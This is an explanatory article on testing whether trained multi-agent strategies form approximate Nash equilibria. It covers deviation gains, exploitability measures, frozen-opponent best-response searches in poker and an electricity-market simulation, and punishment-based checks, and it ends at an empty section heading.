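# Checking approximate equilibria with self-play reinforcement learning

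## Equilibria, deviations and what the check measures

In game theory, a set of strategies for several agents is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. It is an approximate equilibrium if no agent can gain more than some small amount that way. The concept dates to John Nash's work in 1950. It is now a common goal in training artificial agents to play poker, bid in auctions or share a road, but training often comes with no proof that the agents have reached an equilibrium. Researchers therefore test the trained strategies by training one agent to raise its own payoff while the others keep their strategies, then measuring how much it gains.

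### Games, strategies and deviation gains

The usual setting is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, in which several agents act in a shared environment whose next state depends on the current state and all their actions. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) defines one by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of the next state, an initial state, and a horizon H, the number of steps before play ends. In most work, each agent receives a numerical reward at every step and tries to maximize the expected total. In this paper, each agent instead has a task, such as crossing an intersection before another car, and its payoff is the probability of completing that task.

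A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what has happened so far. Agent i's strategy is πᵢ, the other agents' strategies are π₋ᵢ, and the profile, with one strategy per agent, is π. A candidate profile is a profile being tested. The expected payoff uᵢ(π) is what agent i earns on average when every agent follows π, taken over the randomness in the environment and the strategies.

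A best response is a strategy that earns an agent the highest possible expected payoff against given strategies of the others. In symbols, it is a πᵢ′ that maximises uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ). In a Nash equilibrium every agent already plays one, so for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ′:

uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(π)

An ε-Nash equilibrium loosens this by a fixed amount ε:

uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(π) + ε

It is convenient to give the quantity being bounded a name. Agent i's deviation gain is the most it could add to its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy:

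Δᵢ(π) = max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)

An agent's deviation gain is never negative, because keeping its current strategy counts as a deviation with zero gain. A profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when every agent's deviation gain is at most ε. In a check, ε is the tolerance, or the largest gain the check allows.

### A prisoner's dilemma over ten rounds

Two agents play the same simple game ten times in a row. In each round both choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect, and they receive these payoffs (the first agent's comes first):

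| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the candidate profile is that both players always cooperate, whatever the other does. Each earns 10 × 3 = 30. If one player defects in k rounds, its partner still cooperates, so the defector earns 5k + 3(10 − k) = 30 + 2k. Defecting in all 10 rounds earns the most, 50. The deviation gain is therefore 20 in total, or 2 per round. A tolerance of 5 rejects this profile if payoffs are totals and accepts it if they are averages per round.

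If both agents always defect, each earns 10. An agent loses a point for every round in which it cooperates alone, so the deviation gain is zero and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Each would do better, earning 30, if they switched to cooperation together, but the definition covers only changes that one agent makes by itself.

### Maximum, average and sum

Each agent has its own deviation gain, but authors tend to report a single number, usually called exploitability. They do not all compute the same quantity under that name.

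Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, take the maximum deviation gain over agents. This matches the definition directly, because a profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium if and only if its maximum deviation gain is at most ε. Jothimurugan and colleagues call the same quantity ε_min. On a road-crossing task with three cars, one of their baselines, in which the agents run a learning algorithm in parallel, had an average ε_min of 0.51. So at least one car could typically have raised its probability of success by about 0.5 by driving differently.

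Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, take the average. The sum has its own name, NashConv, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses to measure how fast an algorithm approaches equilibrium. The three forms agree on exact equilibria, where all of them are zero, and can disagree everywhere else. In the ten-round dilemma, with payoffs as totals:

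| Candidate profile | Gain, first agent | Gain, second agent | Maximum | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| First always cooperates, second always defects | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Both always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the first agent could gain 10, but the average form passes the profile at a tolerance of 6. As Fan and Farina point out, an average of at most ε guarantees only that the maximum is at most n times ε, where n is the number of agents. With ten agents, one agent could gain 0.5 even though the average is 0.05. The sum is never smaller than the maximum, so it never passes a profile that fails the definition, but it can reject one that meets it. At a tolerance of 20, two unconditional cooperators are an ε-Nash equilibrium, but their gains sum to 40.

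For two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) starts from how far each player's worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game, the payoff that player would get if both sides played optimally. The two players' shortfalls add up to the same total as their deviation gains, but a single player's shortfall and deviation gain can differ. In rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose one player always chooses rock and the other always chooses paper. Either strategy can lose every round, and the value of the game is 0, so both shortfalls are 1. But the rock player would gain 2 by switching to scissors, while the paper player, who already wins every round, would gain nothing by switching. With a tolerance of 1 per player, this profile passes a check based on shortfalls but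 fails one based on deviation gains.

### Learning, and two things called self-play

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good strategy by trial and error. The learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and sees the next state. Over many repetitions it shifts towards actions that lead to a higher total reward. In Q-learning, one of the basic methods, the learner estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and corrects the estimate after each step. A Q-learner that faces an unconditional cooperator in the ten-round dilemma will sometimes try defection, receive a reward of 5 instead of the 3 it gets for cooperating, and drift towards defecting in every round. It learns this by playing and does not need to know the rules in advance.

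An agent's learning problem depends heavily on whether the other agents keep their strategies fixed while it learns. If they do, they are part of the environment. In Murphy's formula, from agent i's side, the probability of each next state is the true probability given everyone's actions, averaged over what the others are likely to do. With fixed strategies those averages don't change, so agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a definite best answer. If the others are learning too, the averages change, and agent i's own play helps change them. For example, defection earns 5 against a partner that still cooperates but 1 once the partner has learned to defect.

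Both arrangements are called self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for an agent that trains against copies or past versions of itself. According to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree-search methods that learn, many authors give the term different meanings, perhaps because no standard definition exists. The distinction that matters for checking equilibria is whether the opponents adapt. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used both arrangements on one agent, Solly, which plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They trained Solly against its own current, constantly changing strategy, which is self-play proper. Then they froze a copy of Solly and trained a separate agent purely to beat it, which is a best-response search against a fixed opponent.

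Self-play of the first kind can produce a candidate profile, but it does not guarantee that the profile is an approximate equilibrium. In the simplest version, each new agent trains against the latest one, so in rock-paper-scissors the agents cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Zhang and colleagues describe such cycling as a persistent risk in games where strategies beat one another in a circle. Murphy notes that self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, but may oscillate in poker-like games and games with mixed interests, and produce strategies that are easy to exploit.

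### The check in three steps

To check a candidate profile, we first estimate each agent's payoff by playing the profile many times. Then, for each agent in turn, we search for its best deviation, estimate what that deviation earns, and compare the gain over the agent's original payoff with ε. For two unconditional cooperators, each agent earns 30 under the profile and 50 from its best deviation. The gain is 20, so the profile fails for any ε below 20.

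Most of the difficulty is in the second step, which requires a best-response oracle, a procedure that takes the other agents' strategies and returns an exact or approximate best response. In small games, an exact oracle is available. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, computes best responses by linear programming, without sampling. Timbers and colleagues put two-player limit Texas hold'em, with roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, at the edge of what exact calculation can manage, and the no-limit version has around 10¹⁶⁰. In games too large for exact calculation, a trained learner replaces the exact oracle, and the strategy it learns is the learned deviator. In the frozen-opponent test, all the other agents keep their candidate strategies while the learner trains. In the punishment test, they respond to deviation as harshly as they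 can.

Adalat and colleagues ran the frozen-opponent version on eight tasks, with a tolerance of 0.05 in an agent's probability of reaching its goal. They played each finished profile for 1,000 episodes in each of five training runs. Then they froze each agent's opponents in turn, kept training that agent with the same algorithm for a fixed extra budget, and added up the gains. For the profiles they selected, seven of the eight sums were below 0.05. The exception, a task about harvesting a common resource, scored 0.206. They rightly treat the low scores as a heuristic, not as certificates, because the search was finite and the payoffs were estimates. A profitable deviation that has been found and measured well is enough to reject a profile, but failing to find one is convincing only to the extent that the search method is good at finding them.

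### Why checking differs from finding

Finding an equilibrium means choosing all the strategies together so that each is a best response to the rest, because changing one may mean the others are no longer best responses. Checking a given strategy profile only requires solving n separate maximisation problems, one per agent, with the other agents' strategies held fixed.

Complexity theory supports this for one-shot games. Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), present the proofs that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which theorists expect no fast general method. The result holds even for an ε-Nash equilibrium whose ε shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. Hart and Nisan's *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2013) counts how many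 entries of the payoff table an algorithm must look up. Finding an approximate equilibrium among n players takes exponentially many lookups, but checking one takes only polynomially many. For each player, the checker samples the other players' actions, averages the payoff of each action the player could take instead, and tests whether any average beats the player's present payoff by more than ε.

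Sampling suffices in that argument because the check tolerates small errors. If the check had to be exact, one altered payoff anywhere in the table could turn an equilibrium into a non-equilibrium, so with two actions per player the checker would have to read essentially all 2ⁿ combinations. The advantage also does not extend to every stricter notion of equilibrium. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) proves that verifying a perfect equilibrium, one that survives small mistakes by the players, is NP-hard even with three players who all want the same thing.

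In a Markov game, the alternatives are whole strategies. In the ten-round dilemma, an agent that can react to its partner's earlier moves has 1,023 situations to plan for, and so 2¹⁰²³ deterministic strategies, which is far too many to average over. Fixing the partner makes the problem much smaller. Against an unconditional cooperator, only 1,024 sequences of the agent's own moves can occur, and their payoffs depend only on the number of defections.

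Because finding and checking are separate, researchers can also take shortcuts in the search and still check the result strictly. Bosshard and colleagues' auction solver, in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018), searches with simplified strategies and other shortcuts, and measures how much each bidder could gain by deviating only at selected valuations of the goods. A separate phase must then establish that this gain stays below ε at every valuation.

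### Why winning matches is not enough

A tournament between the agents may not reveal how exploitable the winner is, though it would be a simpler way to choose one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks uniformly at random ties, on average, with one who always picks rock. But no opponent can earn more than 0 on average against the random player, while anyone who plays paper beats the rock player every time.

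The same gap appears in games people play. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement learning method, A2C, on Leduc poker, a small test version of the game. The agent lost to a near-equilibrium opponent by about 0.72 units a game, which looks like a moderate weakness. But the exact deviation gains against it summed to 4.78, or about 2.4 units per seat, slightly worse than for an agent that acts at random. A near-equilibrium opponent plays safely and does not try to exploit weaknesses. Solly's results in two-player Liar's Poker show a similar pattern. It won 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against OpenAI's o3, but only 44% against the agent that Dewey and colleagues had trained to beat it.

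Matches still provide information that exploitability misses. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. To tell such programs apart, they also consider how much training it takes to find the exploit. Low exploitability protects a player against all opponents only in two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy can do badly when the others are not playing their part of the equilibrium, so Dewey and colleagues made games against elite human players their main evaluation and the trained exploiter a secondary one.

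## Training one agent against frozen opponents

### The problem one agent faces

Frozen opponents are part of agent i's environment. If their strategies depend only on the current state s and agent i takes action aᵢ, the probability that the next state is s′ is

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ over a₋ᵢ of π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and P for the rules of the environment. The same averaging gives agent i a fixed expected reward for each action in each state. This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting over time, and an optimal strategy in it is exactly a best response to π₋ᵢ. Any algorithm that solves such problems can therefore serve as a best-response oracle.

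In many games the other agents know or remember things that agent i can't see. A poker opponent holds private cards, and a partner in a repeated game may keep count of past defections. The other agents' strategies are still fixed, but their actions depend on this hidden information, so the state has to include it. Agent i then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which it sees only part of the state and has to infer what it can about the rest from its observations.

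For example, agent i may play the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a partner of unknown type. With probability 3/4 the partner cooperates unconditionally. With probability 1/4 it is strict, meaning it cooperates until agent i first defects and defects from then on. Always cooperating earns agent i 30 against either type. Always defecting earns it 50 against the unconditional cooperator and 5 + 9 = 14 against the strict partner, or 41 on average. No other strategy does better, so the deviation gain is 41 − 30 = 11.

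Suppose the tester gives the learner the partner's type as an input. The learner will defect throughout against the unconditional cooperator, earning 50, and only in the last round against the strict partner, earning 32. The average is 45.5 and the measured gain is 15.5, but agent i can't play this strategy because it doesn't know the partner's type. The learned deviator must therefore act only on what agent i observes. The tester may still use the partner's strategy, including the 3/4 and 1/4 odds, because a best response is defined against known strategies.

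### The procedure

For each agent i in the candidate profile, the tester does the following:

1. Fix the strategies of all the other agents. Switch off their learning and any exploration noise that training added to their actions, but keep the randomness that belongs to the strategies themselves.
2. Train agent i to maximise its own payoff, in several independent runs with different random seeds.
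3. Play the strategy from each run for a batch of episodes and keep the one with the highest average payoff. This is the learned deviator.
4. Play the learned deviator and agent i's original strategy on a fresh batch of episodes, with the same random draws for both where possible. The difference between their average payoffs is the estimated deviation gain.
5. Restore agent i's original strategy and move on to the next agent.

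The profile fails if any agent's gain exceeds ε by more than sampling error can explain.

Several runs are worth doing because a single run can settle on a mediocre strategy. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which concerns training for very large populations of agents, describes a search that trains three best responders independently, each with a different method, and keeps the highest result. On most tasks the two weaker methods reached at least 97% of the strongest method's value, and on a battle task at least 94%. The paper calls the result a lower bound on exploitability. This is true of any such search, because a learned deviator is a strategy that the agent could really play, so its true payoff can't exceed that of a best response.

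If the seats in a game differ, each seat needs its own search. Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter of their agent Solly for each bidding position in Liar's Poker. The exploiters earned about 1.0 units per round against a copy trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against much later copies. In a zero-sum game, the original payoffs sum to zero across the seats, so the exploiters' average reward is also their average gain. In other games, the tester has to subtract each agent's original payoff to find the gain.

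### Why the chosen run needs fresh episodes

The selected run's average payoff from step 3 is too high on average, because the selection partly favors lucky runs. Reporting that payoff is therefore not a substitute for step 4.

Matching pennies shows how large the error can be. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Against an opponent who picks each side half the time, every strategy earns exactly 0 on average, so the true deviation gain is 0. Suppose a tester trains ten deviators against this opponent and plays each for 100 rounds. Each deviator's average payoff has a standard error of 0.1, and the largest of the ten averages about 0.15. With a tolerance of 0.1, the tester would reject an exact equilibrium about three times in four.

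If the tester plays the winner for another 100 rounds, its average payoff over those rounds is unbiased but still exceeds 0.1 about one time in seven. With 10,000 fresh rounds, the standard error falls to 0.01 and a false rejection becomes very unlikely. A tester who reuses the selection episodes will reject more good profiles as the number of training runs grows, because more runs inflate the winner's average further.

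*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) discusses the general problem that the largest of several sample averages overestimates, on average, the largest true mean. The most common remedy is cross-validation, which uses one part of the data to choose a run and another to measure it. This tends to underestimate the largest mean, because noise can lead the tester to choose a run that is not the best. Underestimating is the safer error for this check, since the result is still an unbiased estimate of what one available deviation earns.

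### Why the other agents must stop learning

One might instead let all the agents keep training and see whether they stay where they are. Matching pennies shows why this doesn't work. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of showing heads, and write u = x − ½ and v = y − ½, so that the only equilibrium is u = v = 0. The first player's expected payoff is 4uv and the second player's is −4uv. If each player repeatedly adjusts its own probability in the direction that raises its own payoff, with step size η, the updates are

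u ← u + 4ηv

v ← v − 4ηu

With infinitely small steps, the pair (u, v) circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) shows that this motion is equivalent to a mass moving on a spring. With any finite step size η, each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16η², so the players spiral outwards. At η = 0.05, the distance doubles about every 35 updates until the probabilities reach their limits. Players who start exactly at equilibrium also leave it, because the first sampling error moves them away.

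When players learn simultaneously, the learning rule determines whether their strategies circle the equilibrium, move away from it or converge to it. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning from evolutionary game theory, players without memory cycle around the equilibrium and never reach it. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (2023) reports that play tends to move away from the equilibrium when both players can react to earlier rounds. *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024) reports that when only one player has a memory, the other's strategy converges to the equilibrium from any starting point. The game and its equilibrium are the same in every case, so the movement of the strategies isn't evidence of whether the starting profile was an equilibrium.

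Joint training can also hide a large gain. Two unconditional cooperators in the ten-round dilemma each earn 30. If both keep learning, they are likely to end up defecting and earning 10 each. A tester comparing payoffs before and after training would record a loss of 20 for each agent and might accept the profile as an approximate equilibrium. If one agent is frozen, the other learns to defect and earns 50, so the tester measures the true gain of 20.

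Freezing the opponent also works in matching pennies. If one player is frozen at choosing heads with probability ½, the other's expected payoff is 0 whatever it does. Its strategy may therefore drift during training, so the tester should compare payoffs and ignore how far the strategy has moved.

### Local best response and approximate best response

Much of the early work on searching for deviations in large games came from computer poker. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Limit hold'em fixes the bet sizes, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips. Amounts are usually measured in big blinds, the big blind being the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.

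Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR), which involves no training. LBR plays hands against the frozen program and keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of cards the program might hold. After each action by the program, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have taken that action with that pair, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The probabilities are exact because LBR has access to the program's strategy.

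LBR then looks one action ahead. It assumes that the opponent may fold at once, but that otherwise both players will check or call until the end of the hand. If w is the probability of winning at the showdown and c the number of chips needed to call, then

value of calling = w · pot − (1 − w) · c

value of betting b more = f · pot + (1 − f) · [w′ · (pot + b) − (1 − w′) · (c + b)]

where f is the probability that the opponent folds and w′ is the probability of winning against the hands that don't fold. LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero. With 10 chips in the pot, nothing to call and w = 0.4, checking is worth 4. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 60% of the time and w′ is 0.25, the bet is worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5, so LBR bets.

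This simple method was enough to show that some strong programs were far from equilibrium. Lisý and Bowling tested four no-limit programs built for the annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. With 97.5% confidence, each was exploitable for more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Yet the top three entries in 2016 finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another.

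LBR's failure to beat a program is much less informative than its success. LBR lost 0.536 big blinds per hand to a program that used full information about the cards but only a few bet sizes. An exact best response limited to the same bet sizes won 0.09 big blinds per hand against that program. The LBR result alone would have given a tester no sign that the program could be beaten.

Timbers and colleagues replaced LBR's fixed assumption about future betting with a learned one. Their method, approximate best response, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action by simulating many continuations of the game. At each decision:

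1. The program calculates the exact probabilities of the opponent's possible private information, given the opponent's frozen strategy and its actions so far.
2. It samples one possibility and simulates play from there. The frozen strategy chooses the opponent's actions. For its own actions, the search weighs the network's suggestions, the values it has estimated so far and how often it has tried each one.
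3. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the estimates along the path.
4. After many simulations, the program chooses its action according to how often the search took each one.

Training adjusts the network to predict the final payoffs and the actions that the search favored. Earlier versions of this search did not sample hidden information from the exact probabilities. They could beat simple opponents but do not converge to a best response, however long they run. Calculating the exact probabilities requires a game whose possible hidden states fit in memory and access to the opponent's action probabilities. If the tester can only watch the opponent act, the tester can estimate those action probabilities instead. This may weaken the search, but any payoff it achieves against the real opponent is still a valid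 lower bound.

### Comparison with exact answers

Timbers and colleagues tested the method in games where an exact best response is known. In the 2020 version of their paper, the search used a neural network against opponents that play at random. In Leduc poker it found deviation gains summing to 4.07 out of a true 4.74, or 86%. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, it found 1.47 out of 1.56, or 94%. The version published in 2022 reports 98% for Leduc poker.

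Random play is easy to exploit, so the 2022 version adds opponents from CFR+, an equilibrium-finding algorithm, deliberately stopped after ten iterations so that they still had clear weaknesses. Across seven small games, the search recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true gains. These scores may not carry over to the near-equilibrium profiles that a tester most wants to check, because small absolute errors become large percentages of the remaining gain as a strategy gets closer to equilibrium.

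Two simple opponents in full-sized heads-up (two-player) hold'em separate the learned search from LBR:

| Frozen opponent | True sum of gains (big blinds per hand) | Local best response | Approximate best response, 2020 | Approximate best response, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 99% | 69% | 97% |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 65% | 98.9% | 90% |

The numbers show that this was limit hold'em, although the text and the table caption of the 2020 version disagree about whether it was limit or no-limit. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) calculated exactly how much always calling loses to a best response in limit hold'em. The loss is 1.163 big blinds per hand, averaged over the two seats, and doubling it gives the 2.33 in the table.

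In the no-limit game, the loss per hand would be about 43 times as large. Lisý and Bowling explain that a best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything whenever it is more likely than not to win. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it bets on half the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so it gains 200 × ½ × (¾ − ¼) = 50 big blinds per hand. The 2022 version also labels the results as limit.

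Johanson and colleagues could calculate the answer because an opponent who can't see the deviator's cards plays the same way whatever those cards are. For each public situation, their program works out the probabilities of the opponent's possible hands once and reuses them for every hand the deviator might hold. With further shortcuts, this cut the time needed from about ten years, even at three billion game states per second, to 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

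The reversal in the 2020 results comes from what each method assumes or has to learn. LBR values every action as if both players will check or call from then on. An opponent who always calls does exactly that, so LBR's estimates against that opponent are nearly perfect. Its estimates are poor against random play, because a random opponent may later raise, or fold a hand that would have won. LBR counts only the chance of an immediate fold and misses the profit from later mistakes.

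The learned search doesn't rely on that assumption and can discover the profit by playing. Against an opponent who never folds, all the profit comes from judging which hands are likely to win. LBR calculates those odds by dealing out every possible set of remaining cards. A network has to learn them from noisy results, which probably explains much of why the learned search found only 69% of the true gain. In the 2022 version it finds 97%, but its share against random play is lower than before. The share found can therefore change considerably between two versions of the same method, and a tester without an exact answer wouldn't know.

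In the no-limit game, the learned search won 1.259 big blinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, the runner-up in the 2016 competition. LBR had won up to 4.02 from the original Slumbot when Lisý and Bowling restricted LBR to checking or calling in the first two rounds. If the reconstruction is faithful, the learned search found less than a third of the available gain. Timbers and colleagues also ran the search on chess and Go programs, for which no exact answer is available.

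### Ten bidders in an electricity market

Researchers often compare electricity market rules by simulating bidders that learn, and stop the simulation when profits level off. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026) argue in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* that level profits don't show that the bidders have reached an equilibrium, so they check for one with the frozen-opponent test.

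The simulated market has ten generators on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test network with 46 transmission lines. Each simulated day has 96 periods, and in each period every generator offers quantities of power at up to ten rising prices. The market operator chooses the cheapest combination that the network can carry. All the generators trained together for 1,000 simulated days with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. After about 200 days, the average price had settled near 46 to 47 dollars per megawatt-hour.

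Xu and colleagues then froze nine generators at a time and retrained the tenth with the same algorithm and the same form of bid. They compared its old and new strategies on the same samples of electricity demand. The procedure allows several runs with different random seeds, of which the best one counts. The daily profits were:

| Generator | Original profit ($) | Profit after retraining ($) | Change |
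|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 261,890 | 261,517 | −0.14% |
| 2 | 144,694 | 144,642 | −0.04% |
| 3 | 167,445 | 167,372 | −0.04% |
| 4 | 143,990 | 140,142 | −2.67% |
| 5 | 101,837 | 102,165 | +0.32% |
| 6 | 153,937 | 153,961 | +0.02% |
| 7 | 120,578 | 121,109 | +0.44% |
| 8 | 116,157 | 116,051 | −0.09% |
| 9 | 201,244 | 203,792 | +1.27% |
| 10 | 291,998 | 291,519 | −0.16% |

Xu and colleagues record the six losses as gains of zero, so the maximum gain is 1.27% and the average is about 0.20%. They call those six generators non-exploitable and regard the whole profile as an approximate equilibrium. They conclude that comparisons between market rules in their simulation will mainly reflect the rules rather than a failure to reach equilibrium.

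Recording a loss as zero is correct, since a generator can always keep its original strategy. But a loss means that the search missed a strategy known to be available. After retraining, Generator 4 earned 2.67% less profit than before, an error larger than the biggest gain found for any generator. Averaged over all ten generators, retraining lowered profit by 0.11%. These results therefore don't rule out better strategies for the six generators.

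Another experiment in the paper suggests how much the search might miss. In a simpler market with one learner and a fixed rival, Xu and colleagues could calculate the highest possible profit. Late in training, the same algorithm with the same form of bid earned 3.26% less than this on average. If generator 9's retrained strategy fell short by the same proportion, a best response would earn about $210,700, and the generator's deviation gain would be 4.7%, not 1.27%. The two markets differ too much for this to be an estimate of the true gain, but it shows that a search with errors of a few percent can't establish that gains are below one or two percent.

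A small gain for one bidder can also accompany a larger change in the market. When generator 9 switched to its retrained strategy, its profit rose by about $2,500 a day, but the total profit of all ten generators rose by about $20,000, or 1.17%. A difference of around 1% in total profit between two sets of market rules could therefore come from one generator's failure to find a better bid.

Starting the retraining from the generator's existing strategy would make losses like generator 4's less likely. Adalat and colleagues did something similar when they continued training each agent from its current strategy. But this kind of search may stay close to the existing strategy and miss a very different one that earns more, so it makes sense to also retrain from scratch and keep the better result.

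## Using self-play to ask whether deviations can be punished

Two unconditional cooperators fail the frozen-opponent test in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma because neither ever reacts to a defection. Suppose that each instead cooperates until either of them defects, and from then on defects in every round. While both keep to this strategy, they still cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. But an agent that first defects in round k now earns 3 in each earlier round, 5 in round k and at most 1 in each later round:

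3(k − 1) + 5 + (10 − k) = 12 + 2k

Defecting immediately earns only 14. The best deviation is to wait until round 10, when no time is left for punishment, and it earns 32. The deviation gain is 2, down from 20 for the unconditional cooperators, so this pair passes at a tolerance of 5 where they fail.

Jothimurugan and colleagues built a test on this idea. The test determines whether any punishments could turn a candidate profile into an ε-Nash equilibrium. If so, it returns the candidate with those punishments added.

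### Attaching punishments to a candidate

The candidate must be deterministic, specifying one action for each agent in every situation, and it may use only a finite memory. Every agent observes the state and everyone's actions, so if one agent deviates, the others notice immediately. They could not do this if the candidate were random. For example, if an agent is meant to show heads half the time in matching pennies, neither heads nor tails reveals a deviation.

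It also matters that agents observe actions and not just their results. In the driving tasks that Jothimurugan and colleagues use, a car that chooses to move stays where it is 5% of the time. The other cars don't treat a failed move as a deviation, but if they saw only positions, they couldn't tell it from a decision to stay.

Each agent has one punishment strategy for every other agent, so four agents need 4 × 3 = 12. Agent i follows the candidate as long as everyone else does. When agent j departs from it, agent i switches to the strategy aimed at j for the rest of the episode. If two agents depart at the same step, a fixed rule determines which one to punish. The punishment strategies may choose actions at random, even though the candidate does not.

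The punishers try to hold j's payoff as low as they can, knowing that j will respond as well as it can. Let τ be a set of punishment strategies against j, and let π₋ⱼ[τ] mean that the others follow the candidate until j departs from it and use τ afterwards. Agent j's min-max deviation payoff is

Dⱼ(π) = min over τ of max over πⱼ′ of uⱼ(πⱼ′, π₋ⱼ[τ])

The candidate passes if Dⱼ(π) ≤ uⱼ(π) + ε for every agent j. For the two cooperators, Dⱼ(π) is 32 and uⱼ(π) is 30, so the candidate passes if the tolerance ε is at least 2.

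A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one deviator at a time. This makes the problem much easier, because the tester can find the harshest punishments against each agent separately and combine them at the end. If only agent j deviates, the others never use the punishments aimed at anyone else, so those can't affect j's payoff. If nobody deviates, no punishment starts and every agent's payoff is the same as under the candidate. So if any set of punishments makes the candidate an ε-Nash equilibrium, the combined set does too.

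### A two-player game for each agent

To find Dⱼ(π), Jothimurugan and colleagues treat all the agents other than j as a coalition that acts as one player. Agent j tries to maximize its own payoff, and the coalition tries to minimize j's payoff. The coalition ignores its members' own goals, so this is a two-player zero-sum game even if the original agents' goals are partly compatible.

The coalition isn't free to do as it likes from the start, because it must follow the candidate until j departs. The construction puts this restriction into the rules of the game by adding three components to the environment's state:

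- **The candidate's memory.** A candidate may have several stages, such as letting one car through and then another. The memory records the current stage, which determines the candidate's next action.
- **Progress on j's task.** If j's task is to cross before another car, the positions of the cars may not be enough to tell whether it succeeded. Once both have crossed, their positions no longer show which went first.
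- **A flag for whether j has deviated.** While the flag is off, the game replaces whatever the coalition chooses with the candidate's actions. The flag turns on when j first takes an action that differs from the candidate's, and it stays on. From then on, the coalition's own choices take effect.

Agent j receives a reward of 1 when its task becomes complete and −1 if something later undoes it. The total is 1 if the task is complete at the end and 0 otherwise, so j's expected total is its probability of success. The new game has at most 2 × |S| × |M| × |Q| states, where |S|, |M| and |Q| are the numbers of environment states, memory states and stages of progress. The factor of 2 comes from the flag.

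For the ten-round dilemma, the memory and the progress component are unnecessary, because the candidate is always to cooperate and the payoffs are ordinary rewards. Only the flag and the number of rounds left matter. Let W(k) be the most that j can secure with k rounds left when the flag is on, and V(k) the most when it is off. Once the flag is on, the partner's harshest response is to defect, and j can then earn at most 1 a round, so W(k) = k. While it is off, the partner cooperates, and j chooses between cooperating and defecting:

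V(k) = max(3 + V(k − 1), 5 + W(k − 1))

With one round left, defecting is better and V(1) = 5. With two left, cooperating now and defecting in the last round earns 8, while defecting now earns 6, so V(2) = 8. Each further round adds 3, which gives V(10) = 32, the same answer as before.

This backward calculation is called value iteration. In general, both sides act at once, so each state requires solving a small zero-sum game. The game's table has a row for each of j's actions and a column for each combination of the coalition's actions. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Either side may need to randomize, as in matching pennies.

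### How self-play comes in

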